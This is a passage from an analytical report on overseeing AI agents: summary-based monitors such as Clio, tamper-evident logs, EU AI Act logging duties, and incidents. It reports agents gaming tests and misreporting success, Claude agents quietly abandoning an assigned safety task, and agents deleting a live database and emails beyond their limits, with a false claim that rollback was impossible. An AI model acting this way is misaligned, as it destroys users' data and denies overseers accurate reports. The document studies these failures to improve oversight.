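This advantage comes partly from combining interactions, which an extractive intermediary could also do. It could copy the request and final action from each of 300 interactions into one list, where a judge might spot the pattern just as easily. But summaries can describe evidence in screenshots, which software can't quote as text, and their common format makes similar interactions easier to compare. Sumers and colleagues did not test an extractive version, so nobody knows how much these advantages matter.

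The system also flagged attempts to buy components and chemical precursors for explosives. Its instructions did not describe this harm, but Anthropic had told the model to report overtly harmful activity even if it wasn't listed. This is an advantage over a classifier trained on a fixed set of harms. However, even a single attempt to buy such materials could be alarming, so the open-ended instruction probably contributed more to the detection than the summaries did. A monitor that read extracts could have followed the same instruction.

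Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behavior Anthropic found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues conclude that the company's other safeguards were largely working. They may be right, but a monitor that missed subtler misuse would have produced the same result.

### What 96% accuracy means for a report

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions, which came from real users and internal testers. They answered "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" to whether each summary was accurate, meaning free of invented content, and whether it was complete. They rated 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness, which Anthropic considered good enough for judging harm. Between 94% and 96% of the summaries met both standards, depending on how much the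 failures overlapped.

These are good results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. But "Mostly" allows minor errors, so 96% is not the share of summaries without fabrication.

A report on a user combines many summaries, so most reports will include some bad ones. Among 100 summaries, about four should fall short on accuracy. If errors are independent, the chance that none does is

0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017,

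or about 1.7%. For completeness, the expected number is two, and the chance of none is about 13%.

The errors are probably correlated. A user may repeat the same task on the same website in the same language, and a model that misinterprets the task once will tend to do so again. A user could also write text to mislead the summarizer, which is why Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret.

In an extreme case, all the summaries would be inadequate for 4% of users and none would be for everyone else. The average would still be four inadequate summaries per 100, but 96% of reports would contain none. This could be worse for oversight than the independent case, even though fewer reports would contain inadequate summaries. A report based on 96 good summaries and four bad ones will probably describe the overall pattern correctly, but one based on 100 summaries with the same mistake will not,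 and the repetition will make the mistake look confirmed.

Sumers and colleagues found the reports on users highly reliable in practice but gave no accuracy figure for them. They acknowledged that the quality of these reports is harder to measure because the conclusions are more abstract.

A monitor can also fail to recognize harm when its summaries are accurate. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2025) tested monitors on agents carrying out harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or installing a backdoor. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning had an average accuracy of only 77%. Hierarchical summarization improved performance by up to 13%, but Tian and colleagues still considered the monitoring unreliable. Most runs took no more than ten steps, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles the long histories Anthropic built it for.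 The test also didn't include extracts.

### When privacy rules out quotation

Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024), is meant to show what people use Claude for without anyone reading their conversations. Removing names from quotations would not be enough to protect privacy, because neighbors would recognize the writer of a sentence such as "I run the only pharmacy in the village, and I can't pay my staff." Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private even if it identifies a small group rather than one person, such as a business with 15 people.

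Clio first has a model answer questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. Software groups similar answers into clusters. A model then reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Further steps arrange the clusters from specific to general, and an analyst explores the result on a map.

Each step of summarizing and clustering removes detail. In one of the paper's examples, from a public dataset, a user asks for a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. The summary mentions "digital marketing" instead. The conversation then goes into successively broader clusters, about social media captions, social media content, and finally digital marketing strategies for businesses. An analyst at the top level would not know that anyone had asked for a caption. This does no harm for learning what people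 generally use Claude for, but it would be a serious loss for a judge deciding about one user.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The first model has instructions to leave out private information, and so does the model that describes the clusters. Software discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

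Anthropic used a model to check for private information in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The model found it in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of their summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The 1.5% figure is approximate because the same model made mistakes on 2% of a deliberately difficult test set.

Later tests of Clio's privacy gave mixed results. In 2026, a team at Imperial College London tried and failed to identify users from descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy of Clio to show that its summaries can leak private facts about individuals.

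Google uses a stricter approach, *differential privacy*, which mathematically guarantees that the output would be nearly the same with or without any one conversation. Including a quotation found in only one conversation would break this guarantee, because removing the conversation would also remove the quotation. *Urania* (2025) introduced a system of this kind, which *SHIP* (2026) describes as a differentially private version of Clio. A model extracts keywords from each conversation, and software selects the common ones in each cluster, with some random noise, as the basis for the cluster descriptions.

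Google has applied Urania to conversations in which users asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), evaluators in earlier tests preferred Urania's descriptions to ones written without its privacy protections. Descriptions of broad trends may therefore lose little when the writer never sees the original wording, although the preferred descriptions weren't necessarily more accurate.

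### How accurate Clio is

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's stages by hand on ordinary conversations and on ones that safety classifiers had flagged. They also generated about 39,000 artificial conversations on known topics, half of them concerning, and measured how often Clio put a conversation in the right broad category.

| Test | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or concerning conversations |
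|---|---|---|
| Summary reflects the conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster title fits its contents | 99% | 96% |
| Artificial conversation reaches the right category | 94% | 84% |

The first row comes from 200 summaries, of which 96% were accurate overall. This matches the figure for hierarchical summarization, but reviewers answered a different question on a different scale. The most common failure was omission in long conversations about several topics. Summaries that left out some of the user's requests usually kept the more harmful ones. This bias is useful when searching for misuse, but it distorts the picture of what a typical user does.

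The 84% in the last row may underestimate Clio, because the model that wrote the concerning conversations was sometimes evasive and some of the categories overlapped. But sorting a conversation into one of about 20 topics is much easier than working out whether an agent altered a test honestly.

These tests did not compare Clio with an extractive system. Privacy would complicate such a comparison on real users' conversations, but researchers could run it on public conversations.

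### Using Clio to find abuse

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops some privacy protections. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and links the results to accounts. A small number of authorized staff can see these results and read flagged conversations.

In one case, Clio revealed that many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to generate sexually explicit role-play. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it caught some attempts that simple string matching would have missed because of their format.

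Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and researchers looked for clusters where those ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which were against the rules.

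Clio is poorly suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse, because one conversation doesn't form a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove a behavior is absent. They recommend treating its results as leads for investigation, and Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

### Descriptions that assume the worst

In 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received descriptions and counts but could not read the conversations. Anthropic (2026) found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because no one could check the original conversations. The researchers first tried their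 questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". This happens partly because the instructions slightly favor clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, and partly because Claude tends to name a problem when asked for one. If a question about what Claude did wrong doesn't allow the answer "nothing", every conversation will end up in a cluster that describes a fault.

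This bias is tolerable if a person then opens the conversation, since a false alarm takes up only some of the reviewer's time. It is a bigger problem when the description is all anyone will see. The published accuracy figures apply to descriptions of a conversation's topic. Anthropic did not validate descriptions of Claude's behavior or users' emotions in the original tests.

### Monitoring Anthropic's own agents

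Summaries are less prominent in Anthropic's disclosures about monitoring its internal agents. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the monitors read the agents' outputs directly, sometimes with the prompts. They review every instance of some kinds of activity but only a small sample of others. Sampling preserves the exact wording of what is read but leaves most of the record unread. A monitor that reads one interaction in a hundred has a 1% chance of reading any particular incident, however good it is at recognizing misconduct.

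When Anthropic searched for cases in which agents had gained internet access during tests, it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for patterns such as web addresses. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged, about 2% of the total. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. Filtering by pattern worked because the company knew what to look for, but no such pattern would identify a click farm.

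*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), another commentary, describes an incident from the risk report in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety experiment. Their task was to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. One agent had doubts about the task, decided to stop looking for new methods and recorded this in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The researchers were mainly following automated scores, the datasets and summaries, and the scores looked normal. It was three days before anyone noticed the slow progress and opened the notebook.

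An exact quotation from the notebook would have exposed the problem immediately, but someone would have had to choose that line. It is also unclear from the commentary whether the summaries omitted the decision or people overlooked it, so the incident is weak evidence against summaries in particular.

### What outsiders can verify

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from Anthropic, which built them. Its staff graded the summaries, and its reviewers decided which accounts were abusive. The company has been unusually open about Clio's weaknesses, but outsiders can't repeat the tests on the same private conversations.

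Outsiders have a similar problem with the monitoring of internal agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) concludes that they can't judge its overall effectiveness from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed examples of misconduct, but later filters can discard a flagged example before a person sees it. If a monitor flagged 90% of the examples and the filters kept 70% of those, only 63% would reach a reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, but employees may notice only the obvious cases.

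## Audit logs, logging rules and incident reports

An outsider who wants to check a company's claims about its agents needs the agents' logs and some assurance that nobody has edited them. Engineers can supply part of that assurance, and from December 2027 European law will require companies to keep the logs of some AI systems. But most users never open a log and instead read the agent's own account of its work, which can differ from the log.

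### Four accounts of the same work

At least four documents can describe what an agent did. In the example of the altered test, they might contain the following:

| Document | Who produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The software that runs the agent, as the work happens | The request, the edit from 12 to 15, the test results and the agent's messages |
| Extract | An intermediary, afterwards | The changed line, before and after |
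| Summary | An intermediary, afterwards | "The agent changed the test's expected value. It did not repair the program." |
| Agent's report | The agent, usually at the end | "All tests now pass" |

The agent's report is also an entry in the log, which shows that the agent wrote the sentence but not that the program works.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, makes a similar distinction for the links between events. A link is *instrumented* if the software recorded it automatically, as with the link between a tool call and its output. It is *inferred* if a person or model worked it out later, for example by judging that a passage supports a claim. It is *declared* if the agent asserted it, for example by citing a source. Declared links are the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it never used. They include anything an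 agent's written reasoning states about why it acted.

More detailed logging can't always show why an agent acted. Suppose a sub-agent sends a wrong figure and the main agent then deletes a file. The log shows both events and their order, but not whether the main agent would have deleted the file anyway, so an intermediary can't prove that the message caused the deletion by quoting the log. Testing that claim would require rerunning the agent from the same point without the message. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who want auditable agents to log individual steps and use the rest of the budget for replaying runs and for a consistent procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim.

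### A log that reveals changes

Whoever runs the agent can edit an ordinary log file. A *tamper-evident* log lets other people detect such edits. A common design uses a *hash function*, which calculates a short code, called a hash, from any text. The same text always produces the same hash, a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one, and finding a second text with the same hash should be practically impossible.

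Each log entry stores the hash of the previous entry. The hashes in this example are invented and four characters long; the widely used function SHA-256 produces hashes of 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks the agent to repair the program | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent changes the test's expected value from 12 to 15 | 7c1e | a94b |
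| 3 | Test program reports that all tests pass | a94b | 3f60 |
| 4 | Agent writes "All tests now pass" | 3f60 | d2b8 |

The hash of an entry covers both the entry's content and the hash stored in that entry. When the work ends, the company sends the last hash, d2b8, to an outside auditor.

If somebody at the company later rewrites entry 2 as "Agent corrects the program", its hash changes to, say, 51d7, which no longer matches the a94b stored in entry 3. The forger can put 51d7 into entry 3, but that changes the hash of entry 3, so entry 4 needs a correction too. The hash of entry 4 is then no longer d2b8, and the auditor can show that the log has changed. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries causes the same problem.

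Without the outside copy, the forger could recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards in a fraction of a second and produce a consistent chain. The forger could also delete entry 4, because the first three entries form a valid chain without it. How often the company sends a hash also matters. If the auditor had received only a94b, after entry 2, the company could still rewrite entries 3 and 4.

A successful check shows that the entries haven't changed since the company sent the hash, but not that they were true or complete when the software wrote them. If the agent had falsely written "I fixed the bug", the chain would have preserved that sentence too. If the software logs only edits made with the agent's editing tool and the agent changes a file another way, the log will omit that change but the chain will still be unbroken. A dishonest company could also record a false event from the start.

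For a judge who receives verified quotes, the hash chain also shows that the log the software matched them against is still the original. Hashing a summary would show only that nobody had changed the summary.

Checking a single quotation can raise a privacy problem. To confirm that entry 2 belongs to the chain ending in d2b8, the auditor must recalculate the hashes of entries 3 and 4, which requires their full text. The usual remedy is to hash each entry's content separately, then combine the result with the previous entry's hash to calculate the entry's own hash. The company can then show the auditor entry 2 in full and only the content hashes of the others. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar, a commitment to a log's structure that would reveal deletions and reordering without disclosing what the agent sent to its tools. This would suit an extractive intermediary well, but the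 auditor still couldn't tell whether an undisclosed entry changes the meaning of the disclosed one.

### What current systems provide

Few published systems seem to make their logs tamper-evident. Wang and colleagues found no report of tamper-evidence or digital signatures in the descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they reviewed. As these systems are described, their operators could edit, shorten or reorder the logs afterwards. That is acceptable for debugging, where the people who read the log also keep it, but inadequate for an audit.

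The survey may have missed systems because it began with 15 works and followed citations from there. A product can also have protections that its description doesn't mention.

Completeness is harder to establish than integrity, because an event that the software failed to log leaves no record to count. Wang and colleagues say there is no agreed measure of completeness. They suggest running agents in a test environment that records everything, then checking how much of that record the ordinary log contains. Such a test would find gaps only for the tools in the test environment, not for tools connected to the agent later.

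### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its logging duties cover *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI can be high-risk if it is part of a product those laws cover, such as a medical device. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it could delete a database.

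The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after it reaches the market
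- helping the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. They don't have to include input data that led to no match, so a reviewer with only the minimum log could investigate false matches but not cases where the system failed to recognize someone.

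Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, sets how long providers must keep the logs, and Article 26(6) does the same for deployers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If harm comes to light after a year, the company may already have legally deleted the log that would explain it.

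None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation did not change the wording of the three articles.

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | Duties apply from December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | Duties apply from August 2, 2028 |
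| High-risk systems on the market before those dates | Duties apply only if the design changes significantly |
| The same, if intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 |

The logging provisions refer to events and logs, not summaries. A provider that deleted its logs and kept only model-written summaries would probably violate Article 19, which requires it to keep the logs. But Article 12 doesn't specify how detailed the record of an event must be. "Agent edited a file at 14:02" and the full text of the changed line both record an event, but only the full text would reveal the altered test. The three articles also don't mention a model's chain of thought or require tamper-evident logs.

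The EU AI Act's logging rules leave open how people should read the logs. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system based on the provider's instructions. The article doesn't specify whether those people must read any logs themselves or whether a model may select or summarize entries for them, so both extractive and generative intermediaries seem compatible with it. A provider's instructions could be stricter, and the guidelines that the Commission must issue on applying Articles 12 and 26 might settle the question.

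According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have data retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Reports that leave out or overstate

An agent's report can leave out problems that appear in its log. For example, an agent might skip part of a task because a file is missing and not tell the user.

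A log would normally contain the failed attempt to open the file, which the report left out. An intermediary could therefore find the attempt by reading the log, but not by quoting or summarizing the report alone.

Agents can also overstate their results. For example, an agent might test a new training method in ten experiments, see an improvement in only one, and report that the method works. An accurate summary of that report would repeat the exaggeration. To catch it, an intermediary would need to look at the experimental results. The SAURON system does something similar for office tasks by checking claims against logs and files.

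### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the application's live database. According to Lemkin's post, which LatestLY reproduces, when he asked about restoring the database, the agent told him that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He then found that the rollback function did restore it.

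Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later admission that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent's statements fared very differently when people compared them with other evidence:

| What the agent stated | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted production data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this |
| Rollback was impossible | Lemkin recovered the data |
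| It had panicked | None |

The false statement about rollback was potentially the most harmful, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. It was also easy to check, since Replit had documented that rollback covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A reader can't tell which from the wording of the answer.

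The confession deserves as much skepticism as the denial. Logs could show which commands the agent ran and which instructions it had received, but not that it panicked. An intermediary summarizing the conversation might well repeat the claim that the agent panicked, because it makes a coherent story.

According to the documentation, a rollback also discards the AI conversation after the restored point. Repairing the damage could therefore remove evidence of what caused it, unless somebody keeps a copy elsewhere. Lemkin had saved the chats and posted them.

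Fortune reports that Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most valuable change because it limits the damage even if the agent's reports remain unreliable.

### An instruction lost when the context was shortened

When a long task nearly fills an agent's context (the text its model can take in at once), the software may replace the older part with a shorter version. This is called *compaction*, and it means that the agent itself depends on an intermediary for that part of its history.

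In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and according to Yue the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It began deleting emails, and she had to run to its host computer to stop it.

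If Yue's diagnosis is right, the compaction step caused an omission in the strict sense, because it dropped the sentence the agent most needed. Software could use a mixed design that copies users' messages into the shortened context word for word and has a model summarize only the rest. Yue's whole request was 19 words long, so copying it would have taken very little space.

That might not have been enough. Yue's screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and two more orders to stop by 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. The loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain why these had no effect. The agent may not have received them while it was busy, or may have received them and carried on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had already deleted every instruction she could find telling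 the agent to be proactive. She added that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet.

A complete log of the conversation could mislead a reviewer here, because it would show Yue's instruction followed by the deletions, which looks like disobedience. The reviewer would also need a record of the shortened context to see that the agent no longer had the instruction. The screenshot shows the agent's commands and Yue's messages but not that context, so her explanation, though plausible and first-hand, is unconfirmed.

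Public accounts of the incident differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has a summary labeled as AI-generated that describes the agent as ignoring Yue's commands and deleting hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page reports that the agent "attempted" to delete emails and had lost the instruction during compaction. Ignoring an instruction and losing it are different faults with different remedies, and someone who read only one entry wouldn't know about the other explanation.

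### How much one incident proves

An incident can show that a failure is possible in a real product and may suggest a cause that researchers can test. Lemkin's experience shows that an agent cannot always be trusted to report whether the damage it caused is reversible.

Yue's case can't show how often OpenClaw loses a user's instructions when it shortens its context, because nobody has published how many times it has kept them. The failure rate could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

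Collections of incidents don't solve this, because they depend on somebody noticing the failure. A deleted inbox or database is hard to miss, and both victims wrote publicly about their losses. If an agent skips a step because a file is missing and doesn't say so, the user may never find out. Such omissions are probably much more common than the incident databases suggest.

We can't tell from either incident whether a different kind of intermediary would have done better. For compaction, a developer could test this fairly easily by giving agents long tasks that begin with a restriction, such as a ban on deleting anything. The software would summarize the old context freely in every run, but in half the runs it would also keep the user's messages word for word. The developer would then compare how often agents broke the restriction in each half.
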